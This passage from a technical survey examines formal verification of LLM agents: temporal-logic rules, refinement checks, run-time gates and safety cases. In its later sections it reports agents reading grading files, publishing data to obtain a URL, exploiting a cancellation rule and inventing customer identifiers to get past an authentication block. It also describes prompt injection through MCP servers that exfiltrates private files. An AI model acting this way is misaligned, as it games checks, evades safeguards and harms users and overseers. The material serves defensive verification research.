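The EF forms exist largely because CaMeLoT's model drops the conditions of "if" statements. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent bank transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious. The plan shouldn't always change the password, so AF would be wrong, and CaMeLoT uses this formula instead:

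AG(check ⇒ EF change)

This wrongly accepts a plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious, because the model includes a branch with the change but not the condition for taking it. If the outcome of the check were an event in the model, the requirement would be G(suspicious ⇒ F change), which needs an "eventually" operator but not a possibility operator.

Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. That is true of the seven rules, but no LTL formula is equivalent to the password requirement.

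### Loops and "eventually"

In CaMeLoT's model, a loop can always run once more, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe no fairness assumption that would force it to exit. Suppose a plan opens a ticket, scans each attachment in a loop, isolates the machine and resolves the incident. The model contains a run that scans attachments forever, so the plan fails both S3 and S4. Like any plan with a reachable loop, it also fails AF done, Nikolaou and colleagues' formula for termination.

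Whether a loop violates S3 or S4 depends on where it occurs. S4 applies only from the ticket onward, so a loop that ends before the ticket doesn't violate it if the rest of the plan closes the ticket. S3 applies from the beginning, so any loop before the isolation violates it. Trace rules and EF rules don't have this problem. An endless run violates a trace rule only if some finite part of it does, and EF rules still hold because the exit from the loop keeps every later event possible.

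The main tests probably would not have exposed these false alarms, because the safe plan for the security scenario is a single sequence of eight tool calls and the comparison with CaMeL used only rules without "eventually".

A fairness assumption would be easy to defend here, because a loop ends if every tool call returns. CaMeL's restricted Python excludes arbitrary "while" loops, and CaMeLoT doesn't support changing a list in place, so a loop works through a list that can't grow. nuXmv lets a modeller declare that a condition must hold infinitely often, and declaring "the plan is outside this loop" would discard the endless runs. This justification comes from the program itself, and nothing comparable guarantees that a language model will stop searching.

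Without the assumption, the repair step could break a correct plan. CaMeLoT turns each counterexample into feedback for the planning model, which might then remove the loop so that the plan scans only one attachment.

### What CaMeLoT caught

The first experiment compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. CaMeL inspects each tool call as it happens and allows or denies it, so its 28 policies for these tasks are all prohibitions. CaMeLoT can reproduce 22 of them, including every policy for banking and travel but only three of the seven for Slack.

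Excluding the 22 permitted plans that didn't do what the user wanted, the two systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks, permitting 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeL alone blocked nine, mostly because of facts known only at run time. CaMeLoT alone blocked seven, six of them office tasks. The likely cause is excessive caution, since CaMeLoT treats doubtful data as tainted and, for those tasks, could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for the output of only one function in 14.

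In the second experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues altered the safe security plan in seven ways, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. A simplified CaMeL that tracked only tainted data caught one, the plan that blocks an untrusted address. Trace checks would have caught five. Of the other two plans, one never isolates the machine and one never closes the ticket. Catching them requires a check that the missing step eventually happens, or a rule against finishing too early.

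In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the unsafe plans itself, after prompts such as one telling it that time was short and to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught all four plans, two of which broke "eventually" rules. These tests confirm that the checker works on plans designed or prompted to be unsafe, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent would produce such a plan in ordinary use.

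The third experiment concerned the formulas themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the fixed forms with letting language models write CTL directly. They counted a formula as valid if nuXmv accepted its syntax and every name in it referred to a known tool or fact:

| Method | Valid formulas | Tasks with no invalid formula, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 182 of 655 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 574 of 612 | 79 |
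| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 551 of 554 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 493 of 494 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed forms | 182 of 182 | 97 |

Most of the smallest model's errors were invented names. The two Claude models, both from 2025, made four errors in more than a thousand formulas, so ensuring valid formulas is now a weak argument on its own for fixed forms. A better argument is that each form has a known place in the table above, so a tool could choose the right check automatically.

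A valid formula can still express the wrong requirement. The fixed-form method found exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks, or 88 if correctly identified conditional actions count too. In a separate test with 20 requirements, the extracted formulas accepted all 20 correct plans and rejected all 20 faulty ones. Eight of the requirements used AF or EF, but Nikolaou and colleagues chose the 20 to cover the ten forms, so that share doesn't show how common such requirements are.

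The plans in these experiments are also short. None of the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions.

*Soteria* (2026) presents another system that verifies plans before they run. It describes each tool by a precondition and a postcondition, a feature that Nikolaou and colleagues list as future work for CaMeLoT. Soteria checks that every call meets the tool's precondition, which prohibits calls with the wrong data. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck at an intermediate state. In CSP, that is a stable-failures check for deadlock, which wouldn't show that a plan with a loop ever finishes. Soteria also checks that every possible run satisfies the policies, and the type of check this needs depends on the policies.

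### Thirty properties of a host agent and its sub-tasks

Allegrini and colleagues model a host agent that takes a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents or tools. They define 16 properties for the host agent (HP1 to HP16) and 14 for the life of a sub-task (TL1 to TL14). A sub-task's life ends when it is completed, cancelled or in permanent error.

| Properties | Common formula | Number | Weakest sufficient check | Reason |
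|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP7–HP11, such as "no call to a tool that has not passed validation" | AG(action ⇒ condition already met) | 5 | trace | the action itself shows the violation |
| TL7, TL8, TL10, such as "completed only after in progress" | AG(state ⇒ permitted previous state) | 3 | trace | one change of state shows the violation |
| TL9, TL11: error and cancellation are permanent | AG(error ⇒ AX error) | 2 | trace | leaving the state shows the violation |
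| TL12–TL14, such as "after a failure, retry, cancel or report an error" | AG(failed ⇒ AX permitted next state) | 3 | trace, or stable failures if the sub-task must move on | a wrong next state is visible in a trace, but a missing one is not |
| HP1–HP6, HP12–HP14, TL1–TL6, such as "every request gets a reply" | AG(trigger ⇒ AF response) | 15 | hiding check or LTL | no finite run rules out a later response |
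| HP15, HP16: a reply, or a task plan, is possible | EF response | 2 | trace refinement with the agent on the left | one run is enough |

That makes 13 trace checks, 15 "eventually" properties and two possibility properties. Checking them in CSP requires an event for every change of state. Several of the host agent's properties also refer to all sub-tasks of a request, so the modeller has to limit the number of sub-tasks to keep the specification finite.

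The word "next" is ambiguous in TL12 to TL14. If they only limit which states a failed sub-task may move to, a trace check is enough. If the sub-task must also leave the failed state, an agent that keeps it there forever should be rejected. In Lowe's logic, a "next" formula holds when nothing more happens, so for this second reading the developer has to add "live" and use stable failures.

Allegrini and colleagues rely on six of the host agent's properties when they discuss attacks. Two of these, HP9 and HP10, prohibit the agent from calling an unvalidated tool or starting a sub-task too early, and trace checks can verify both. The other four, HP2 and HP12 to HP14, rule out an attacker stalling the agent, and expressing them requires the temporal operator "eventually".

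#### A reply is always possible

Allegrini and colleagues describe HP15 as requiring that it is "always possible" for the host agent to reach a reply. Their formula, EF reply, is weaker. It requires only that some run from the initial state contains a reply, so an agent that answers one request and then crashes satisfies it.

As worded, the requirement translates to AG EF reply, which means a reply must be possible from every reachable state, so it needs CTL.

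As written, HP15 adds little to HP1, which requires that every request eventually get a reply. If at least one request can occur, HP1 already implies EF reply. HP15 is still useful for catching a broken model, because HP1 holds trivially if no request can ever arrive.

#### Every call to another agent gets a response

HP13 requires a response to every call to another agent, and HP14 requires one to every tool call. Allegrini and colleagues classify these as fairness properties and, in the same passage, describe each as both a requirement and an assumption. The difference between a requirement and an assumption matters here because the host agent doesn't control the other agents or tools.

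As an assumption, HP13 is a premise for checking other properties:

G(call ⇒ F response) ⇒ G(request ⇒ F reply)

As a requirement on the host agent, HP13 calls for a timeout. Allegrini and colleagues allow for this by counting a timeout as one way for a call to end. A timeout after a fixed number of clock ticks would make HP13 a deadline property, which a simple refinement check can handle.

HP14 has another ambiguity. In its description, tool calls eventually succeed, but its formula requires only a response, so an error message would satisfy it.

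#### Every sub-task ends

TL1 requires every sub-task to eventually be completed, cancelled or in permanent error. A sub-task can violate this by endlessly failing, being scheduled for a retry and starting again. Allegrini and colleagues mention that retries can run out, but the lifecycle states don't record how many have been used, so the modeller has to add a counter. With at most three retries and no fallback, a sub-task changes state at most 18 times after its creation. Checking that it reaches one of the three end states within 18 changes then establishes TL1, provided the sub-task never gets stuck on the way.

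A sub-task can get stuck if another one fails. Suppose sub-task B needs the result of sub-task A, and A ends in permanent error. TL9 requires A to stay in that state, and HP10 forbids starting B until A is complete. B then waits forever, which violates TL1 and TL5, the rule against waiting indefinitely for another sub-task. The properties can all hold here only if something cancels B, and none of the 30 requires that.

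TL4 and TL11 also conflict when a user cancels a sub-task that is being sent out, before it starts. TL4 requires the sub-task to eventually be in progress, but TL11 requires it to stay cancelled forever. Adding cancellation to TL4 as an acceptable outcome, as TL3 already does, would fix this.

### Scoring runs that have ended

*AgentLTL* presents a temporal language for judging recorded runs of an agent. Each run is a finite list of tool calls, and each rule has a weight. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfies:

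score = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

An "eventually" requirement can be decided once the run has finished. The rule G(search ⇒ F cite) fails if the run ends with no citation after the last search. During the run, the online monitor is supposed to block a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rule, so it leaves the "eventually" check until the run ends.

AgentLTL and Lowe's logic also define "next" differently at the end of a run. In AgentLTL, X φ is false at the last event, whereas in Lowe's logic it is true if nothing more can happen. In AgentLTL, G(scan ⇒ X ¬isolate) therefore rejects a run that ends with a scan, even if nothing was isolated. The formula G(scan ⇒ ¬X isolate) correctly forbids only an isolate event immediately after a scan.

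The built-in predicate Before(approve, isolate) differs from the approval requirement in two ways. It is false if either event never occurs, so a run in which the team denies the request fails the check. It also compares only the first approval with the first isolation, so if the agent handles several alerts in one run, the check misses an unapproved isolation for the second alert.

The predicate Called(t) is formally defined as true throughout a run if tool t occurs anywhere in it. A closure rule of the form G(Called(ticket) ⇒ F Called(resolve)) would therefore accept a run that resolves an incident before opening a ticket. A user-defined predicate can avoid this by checking the current position in the run.

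The benchmark in *AgentLTL* derives rules from a reference run for each task. The six kinds of rules cover the choice of branch, arguments taken from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order of pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments. Apart from rules that forbid a tool, they generally require certain calls, so most belong with the "eventually" requirements until the run ends. Every run ends because the agent is limited to 10d + 10 tool calls at difficulty level d.

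All seven language models tested did worst on rules about the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied only 15% of these rules, so checking answers alone would have missed most of its violations. Blocking a call and warning the agent raised the average compliance score for five of the models and lowered it slightly for the other two. The tools performed simple arithmetic under names such as tool_a, so these rates may not apply to real work.

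The monitor seems to be stricter than its definition. A rule about overall order requires only that the reference calls appear in the run in the right sequence, with other calls allowed in between. An agent can always make all the reference calls in order later, so this rule alone should never block a call. Yet it accounts for 62,811 of the recorded enforcement events, presumably because the software compares each call with the next one expected.

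A run can also score high despite a serious violation. In one published example, the weights total 46.5, and the rule about overall order has a weight of 4, so a run that breaks only this rule scores 0.91. For a requirement such as approval before isolation, a developer should check the result for that rule rather than the average.

*AgentLTL* includes a grounding rule that requires every name or number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal passes because it contains nothing to verify. A stricter prompt raised the share of grounded answers from the larger models, but most of the gain came from refusals.

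Checking a finished run shows only whether that run met the requirement. Even if an agent closes the ticket in a thousand recorded runs, a model checker may still find a run in which it doesn't.

### How many requirements need more than refinement

The seven security rules and the 30 properties of Allegrini and colleagues make 37 requirements. This total excludes the ten forms, because including them would count the seven rules twice. Simple trace checks suffice for 17 of the requirements. They also suffice for S1 if its "until" is weak. Another 17 need "eventually", and two concern possibility. Simple trace checks are therefore not enough for 19 of the 37, or for 20 if the "until" in S1 is strong.

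As written, none of the 37 requirements strictly needs a temporal-logic checker. All 17 "eventually" requirements have the form of "eventually resolve" or closure, so hiding checks can test them on a finite model. The two EF properties can be tested by a refinement check with the agent on the left. Of the ten forms, only enabled reachability needs a temporal-logic checker. Some of the 37 would also need one if "always possible" means AG EF, or if an "eventually" requirement holds only under event fairness, which Murray showed no refinement check can express.

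These shares also depend on each paper's scope. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) considers only invariants, statements that must hold in every state, and leaves liveness to a companion paper. In one example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, so they may overspend if neither can see what the other is doing. In Sterling's design, both agents submit proposals to a central agent, which rejects any that would break an invariant.

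A trace check can verify the spending limit, like any other invariant about events. But a central agent that rejected every proposal would stay within the budget, so meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that any work gets done.

### How far the wording decides

A small change of wording can move a requirement from one class to another. Nikolaou and colleagues first state the closure rule in English, requiring the agent to resolve or escalate a ticket "before you finish". Their formula, S4, replaces that phrase with "eventually". The English version is closer to a prohibition on finishing with an open ticket, and a trace check can verify it for a plan that is known to end.

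The same change works for many of Allegrini and colleagues' properties. HP4 requires the host agent to eventually start every sub-task it has planned. HP11 allows the agent to reply only after it has started them all, and HP1 requires every request to eventually get a reply. If each plan belongs to a request that is still open, HP4 follows from HP1 and HP11, so only HP1 needs a check for "eventually".

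In this way, the 17 "eventually" requirements reduce to five:

- The security plan ends. S3 and S4 then become prohibitions on ending too early.
- Every request gets a reply (HP1). HP2 to HP6 and HP12 become prohibitions on replying too early.
- Every sub-task ends (TL1). TL5 follows directly, and TL2, TL3, TL4 and TL6 become prohibitions on ending too early.
- Other agents respond (HP13), and so do tools (HP14). These can remain assumptions about the surroundings or become timeouts.

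The reduction requires each event to identify the request or sub-task it belongs to. It can also make the requirements stricter. For instance, HP5 requires a result from every sub-task, but its new version would also forbid the host agent from replying before all the results are in, even if the user would prefer a partial answer now.

None of the 37 requirements, even if reworded, would ensure that the agent accepts a stop command or that a user can cancel a sub-task. TL11 requires only that a cancelled sub-task stay cancelled, so a system with no working cancel button satisfies it. A developer who wants the button to work has to add the requirement "cancel is available until the sub-task ends", which needs a stable-failures check.

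## From the checked model to the running agent

The eight-state AGENT can reach isolate only through approve. The same holds for a deployed agent if ordinary code withholds the isolation tool until an approval arrives. If the approval requirement is only an instruction in the prompt, the language model can call the tool straight after an alert, and the result for AGENT does not apply.

### The language model as an unconstrained choice

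The most cautious assumption is that the language model may propose any tool call at any time. In CSP, with t ranging over the agent's tools:

CHOOSER = ⊓ₜ propose.t → (t → CHOOSER □ blocked → CHOOSER)

A call has one event for its proposal and another for its execution. A gate between them, written in ordinary code, either runs the call or returns an error message (the event blocked). If a single event stood for both, CHOOSER would deadlock when the gate refused the call isolate, although a real language model would receive the error and continue.

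The two-state specification from the section on trace refinement can serve as the gate for the approval rule. The gate combined with CHOOSER passes the approval check, so the requirement holds for every language model, even one an attacker controls. This assumes approvals reach the gate directly from the incident team, not as text the language model could have written.

Closure fails because the language model can open a ticket and then propose searches forever. AGENT passed closure only because its fixed sequence was built on the assumption that the language model would go on to ask, isolate and resolve. A developer who relies on such a sequence needs either code that enforces it or evidence that the language model follows it.

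### Extra behaviours and missing ones

For traces, one line of reasoning carries a result from the finite model to the deployed agent:

Spec ⊑T Model and Model ⊑T Deployed imply Spec ⊑T Deployed

The refinement check establishes the first condition. The second condition, that the finite model has every trace of the deployed agent, is an assumption about real software. Adding behaviours to the finite model makes this assumption more likely to hold, and a prohibition that still passes also holds for the deployed agent. The added behaviours can also cause false alarms, because a counterexample may use a run that the agent could never produce.

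"Eventually" requirements are especially prone to false alarms, because a model that leaves out a loop's exit condition, as CaMeLoT's models do, contains an endless run. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks no liveness properties because of the same problem in protocols that coordinate several agents. A reviewer in such a protocol may reject a draft any number of times, so a check for guaranteed termination would reject correct protocols.

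If the model leaves out some of the agent's behaviours, checking it can miss real faults. For example, if the model caps searches at three per alert but the code does not, the model can pass the closure check even though the agent can search forever.

| Change to the finite model | Prohibitions | "Eventually" requirements | Possibility requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has runs that the agent cannot produce | a failure may be false | a failure may be false, often because of an endless loop | a pass may be false |
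| It lacks runs that the agent can produce | a pass may be false | a pass may be false | a failure may be false |

The stop requirement needs more care, because an extra transition adds traces but removes refusals. Suppose a modeller adds a stop transition to every state of SELECTIVE, assuming that extra behaviours are harmless. SELECTIVE can then no longer refuse stop, so it passes the check, but the deployed agent can still ignore the operator, depending on its language model's output. For this requirement, the checked model must also include every refusal of the deployed agent. Writing the language model's options with ⊓ instead of □ preserves those refusals.

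Limits on the size of a model can also remove behaviours. By default, Xia and colleagues let each message queue hold at most three messages. If a run would need a fourth, the checker reports a violation instead of silently dropping the run, so a model can't pass because the limit hid a run. When the checker ran out of time on a large model, they sometimes simplified the retries in the model but kept them in the running system, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee. On one such task, the verified version did no better in practice than the unverified one.

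### Actions with no event

An agent can also take actions for which the model has no event. The agent's own log is an unreliable record of these actions because it lists the commands the agent issued, not what those commands did. If an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log includes only the command that ran the script, not the files it read or where it sent them.

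*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) observes the agent from outside. It isolates the agent and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and any program it launches. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer, so a script that the agent launches cannot read a file on that machine without leaving a record.

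The study covered 77 tasks, each run three times, using OpenAI's Codex software for running agents and three language models. Among the tasks whose three runs all passed the benchmark's tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. In 7% it read the files used for grading, and in 17% it did not use the guidance developers supplied. In one task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. It passed all nine tests even though almost every lookup failed, and it based its answer mainly on three odd-looking identifiers.

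A second analysis checks for forbidden system calls, such as reading a private key. Its general rules detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Bühler and colleagues compare the first analysis to checking liveness and the second to checking safety.

A developer could use such recordings to test the assumption that the model has every trace of the agent. Each recorded action that matters to a rule should correspond to an event in the model. If one doesn't, the model is missing that action. For the alert agent, a developer could find a shell command that changes the firewall this way. A request to a cloud service that disconnects a machine elsewhere is harder to spot, because AgentSpy's summary of a run lists the computers the agent contacted, but someone still has to work out what the request did. Recordings also cover only the runs that took place.

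Some gaps are hard to foresee. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website to get a URL it could cite. A modeller who listed the agent's official tools would probably not have thought to include an event for publishing data.

### Wrong specifications

Even with a faithful model, an unsafe agent can pass if the specification is wrong. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their 38 studies that specification is the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). GPT-4o wrote valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, so a checker would have accepted nearly all of its translations, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

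These percentages don't transfer directly to rules for agents. A planning problem in PDDL describes a starting situation and a goal, which is a different task from turning "no isolation without approval" into a formula. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Dantas and colleagues themselves place little weight on the exact numbers. They graded the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a scale that originated in medicine:

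| Certainty | Number of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Moderate | 2 | none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark; over 90% of translations into LTL have valid syntax |
| Very Low | 7 | 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL translations are correct; blocking unsafe actions leaves few tasks done safely and correctly |

"Very Low" means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Even these grades are generous, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The review's first search also missed ten papers, including *PAT-Agent*, that all three screeners accepted when Dantas and colleagues repeated the search in September 2026.

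People can correct a language model's translations, though this takes time and still leaves errors. In *Soteria*, a language model drafted the rules for three benchmarks of agent tasks, and researchers checked them clause by clause against the written policy. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules. The researchers still found rules to correct and others to add while auditing their experimental results.

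An example in *Soteria* shows how an agent might satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose. An airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings. In a run without guardrails, an agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, which *Soteria* describes as an unintended workaround. But the published cancellation rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class or another valid ground, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and cancelled it would seem to satisfy the rule.

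### A verified protocol passed on as a prompt

In TraceFix, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads a task and designs a protocol for several agents, which share resources through locks and exchange messages through fixed channels. It writes each agent's part as a process in PlusCal, a programming-style notation for TLA+. Where an agent must choose, an "either/or" statement makes the checker, TLC, follow both branches. If TLC finds a fault, such as a deadlock or a lock that no agent releases, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol.

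Of 48 tasks, 30 passed on the first attempt and the rest needed at most four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In seven cases, an agent committed to waiting for one message before it knew which message would arrive. In CSP terms, it made an internal choice where it needed an external one. The repair was to have it wait for either message.

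TraceFix then copies each agent's verified process into that agent's prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels and operations on undeclared locks, but it does not enforce the order of steps. The language model can still send a permitted message at the wrong moment or wait for one that no agent will send.

Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents, with 432 runs of GPT-5 mini for each:

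| How the agents coordinate | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in the prompt, without the monitor's protocol checks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a mediator performs all coordination | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| shared chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

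(In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. TLC did not check for it.)

TLC had found no deadlock in any of the final protocols, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute the stuck runs to agents that took steps out of order. They suggest having the monitor track each agent's place in the protocol, which would bring the running system closer to the model TLC checked.

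Verification still helped. On 15 tasks run under the same monitor, deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with an unverified version of the protocol and 14.1% with a verified version, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. Basing the prompt on a correct protocol therefore made these failures less frequent, but the proof of deadlock freedom no longer applies when agents follow the protocol as a prompt.

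### Replaying counterexamples on real software

When a check fails, the fault may exist only in the model. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) test for this by trying each counterexample on live software. They study the protocols through which agents reach tools and each other, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They extract the binding clauses from a protocol's documents and translate them into a TLA+ model. TLC then looks for violations of 11 security principles, such as the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. When it finds one, an adapter converts the steps of the counterexample into real calls to the protocol's software.

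The first version of this work reported 33 violations in five protocol specifications and 42 tests on real implementations. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study, found 35 violations and confirmed 12 of them in implementations, using 80 tests. In one confirmed case, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitize tool output, but five texts with planted instructions passed through the official software unchanged. Another violation did not appear in the implementation because the web layer beneath the protocol supplied a protection that the specification lacked.

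Both studies label a counterexample "Model-Fail" when it exists only because of an error in the formal model. When the documents allow several readings, Zheng and colleagues include them all as alternative branches. This deliberately adds behaviours to the model so that a pass does not depend on guessing the right reading.

They also combined protocols in pairs, and 30 of 43 security requirements failed in the combined models. Suppose an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read local files. An instruction planted on a web page can make the agent read a private file and send its contents out through the first server. Each server behaves as designed, so separate models of the two servers contain no violation. A developer who checks each of the alert agent's tools separately can miss the same kind of violation.

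Replay can confirm a failure but not a pass. The models in *AgentRFC* have two or three agents, and Zheng and Zhang note that finding no violation at that size does not guarantee that larger systems have none.

### Enforcing the rules as the agent runs

A developer can check every tool call before it runs instead of trusting the agent to follow a verified plan. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, does this for rules about order, such as "authenticate the user before opening an order". It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, translates the record and the rules into logic, and uses an automatic solver to check whether they are compatible. If they aren't, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. With open-weight models it can regenerate just part of the call, but commercial services don't give it enough access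 for that, so it has to request the whole call again.

On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and in all cases with it. The share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rate of following the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within them rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

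*Soteria* uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to check the plan before execution. During execution, the language model receives the remaining steps of the plan as a guide, and a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan usually contains another way to proceed.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, *Soteria* reports no rule violations, while no competing method kept more than 93% of runs free of violations on any benchmark. In an experiment on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, verifying the plans raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. Verification alone helped little because some plans weren't fully verified and the language model didn't always follow the others.

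*Soteria* also improved the rate of tasks completed without a violation, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The lead is less certain in some settings. In five repeated trials with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning attempts, *Soteria* averaged 50.8% and its closest competitor 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On a harder benchmark of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without guardrails, but only 11.6% while following all the rules. With *Soteria*, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. It still left more than four fifths of the tasks unfinished, which a perfect compliance record does not show.

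### Why blocking does not finish the task

Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case. In a study of customer-service agents, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked a call for lack of authentication, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past it. The layer blocked many of those attempts too, and the agents kept trying new identifiers until the task stalled.

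This is one study of two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which may have struggled with the tasks even without blocking. Agent-C and *Soteria* got better results on similar tasks with mostly stronger models, and both help the agent find a permitted action after a block. So blocking need not prevent an agent from completing its tasks, though neither system can guarantee that it will complete them.

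The reason, as CHOOSER shows, is that a gate can only run or block what the language model proposes. It can always enforce a prohibition by blocking the prohibited event. But closure requires an event to occur, and the language model may never propose it. The language model can instead make harmless searches forever, repeat a blocked call forever, or end its turn with a ticket open, and blocking more proposals can't prevent any of these.

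Both systems can express requirements of this kind, but their monitors can only report that one is unmet. Agent-C accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it". If the language model tries to end the session before making a required call, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. *Soteria* has a rule that the agent must read back every file it writes. Dafny can confirm that a plan includes this step on every path to success, which is simpler because *Soteria* accepts only plans without loops. But at run time the monitor tests the rule only when the task ends, too late to prevent the omission.

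Ordinary code can sometimes perform the missing action itself. For example, the gate could count the tool calls after each ticket and, once the count reaches 20, stop accepting proposals and escalate the ticket. A timeout could also escalate the ticket if the language model stops proposing anything. Closure would then hold for CHOOSER, and therefore for any language model, as long as the escalation tool works. This works because escalating a ticket takes no judgement. No simple program can work out which machine an intruder has reached, so whether the agent handles an incident well still depends on the language model.

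### Proving the surrounding code correct

The guarantees now depend on the gate, the counter and the timeout, which can have bugs like any other program, as the unenforced limits in *Bounded Loops* showed. Developers can verify this code more thoroughly than they can verify a language model, because it is short and has a precise meaning.

Language models can do part of this work. In one approach that Dantas and colleagues review, a language model writes code along with statements of what must hold before and after it runs, and Dafny checks the code against those statements. DafnyPro, a system of this kind, got 86% of proofs right on a benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best, though this figure is also graded Very Low. Google's VeriGuard applies proof to the gate itself by generating a policy for the agent, verifying it in advance and then using it as a run-time monitor.

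For the alert agent's gate, the property to prove would be that the code runs `isolate` only when the two-state specification permits it. The proof would cover only calls that pass through the gate, so it could not rule out a disconnection by another route.

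## What each result can support in a safety case

A proof that the gate enforces the approval rule is only part of the argument that the alert agent is safe to deploy. The company also needs reasons to believe that every isolation goes through the gate, that only the incident team can send an approval, and that unapproved isolation is the harm to worry about. A safety case sets out the proof and these reasons together.

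### Claims, argument, evidence and assumptions

According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a safety case has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and car-making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

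*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts more precisely. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. It lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for AI systems, alongside tests, expert judgement and operating data.

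A safety case needs to state its assumptions separately. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, gives them their own shape in the diagram. No model checker can establish a typical assumption such as "all hazards have been identified". For example, the four requirements on the alert agent don't mention confidential files, so an agent that meets all four could still publish a confidential file.

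Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that most work on frontier AI uses safety cases only to justify releasing a finished system. They argue that an aerospace engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that its safety case stays in use until the engine is retired. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise treats a safety case as a shared understanding of how to manage safety, not only a document. A model check can easily become paper safety, because someone can record a pass at launch and never run the check again.

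Feakins and colleagues also point to a published AI safety case that puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence were a model check, the missing argument would be the one for applying the finite model's result to the running agent.

### Proofs as evidence

The usual way to fit a proof into a safety case is to split "the system meets the requirement" into three claims:

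1. The formal model represents the system.
2. The formula represents the requirement.
3. The model satisfies the formula.

A proof or a model check establishes only the third. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, applied this pattern to Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure area with a card and a fingerprint reader. They proved three security requirements for which the original developers had given only semi-formal arguments. The proofs failed at first because the original specification omitted some conditions that must hold in every state. Attempting a proof can therefore improve a safety case by exposing such omissions, even before the proof succeeds.

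Some requirements include a probability. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) first proves, without the probability, that the vehicle's components together give the required guarantee if each behaves as assumed. It then argues that the assumptions all hold with a probability of at least 0.99. The machine-checked proof is the only evidence for one goal in the case, and engineers have to support the 0.99 figure by other means.

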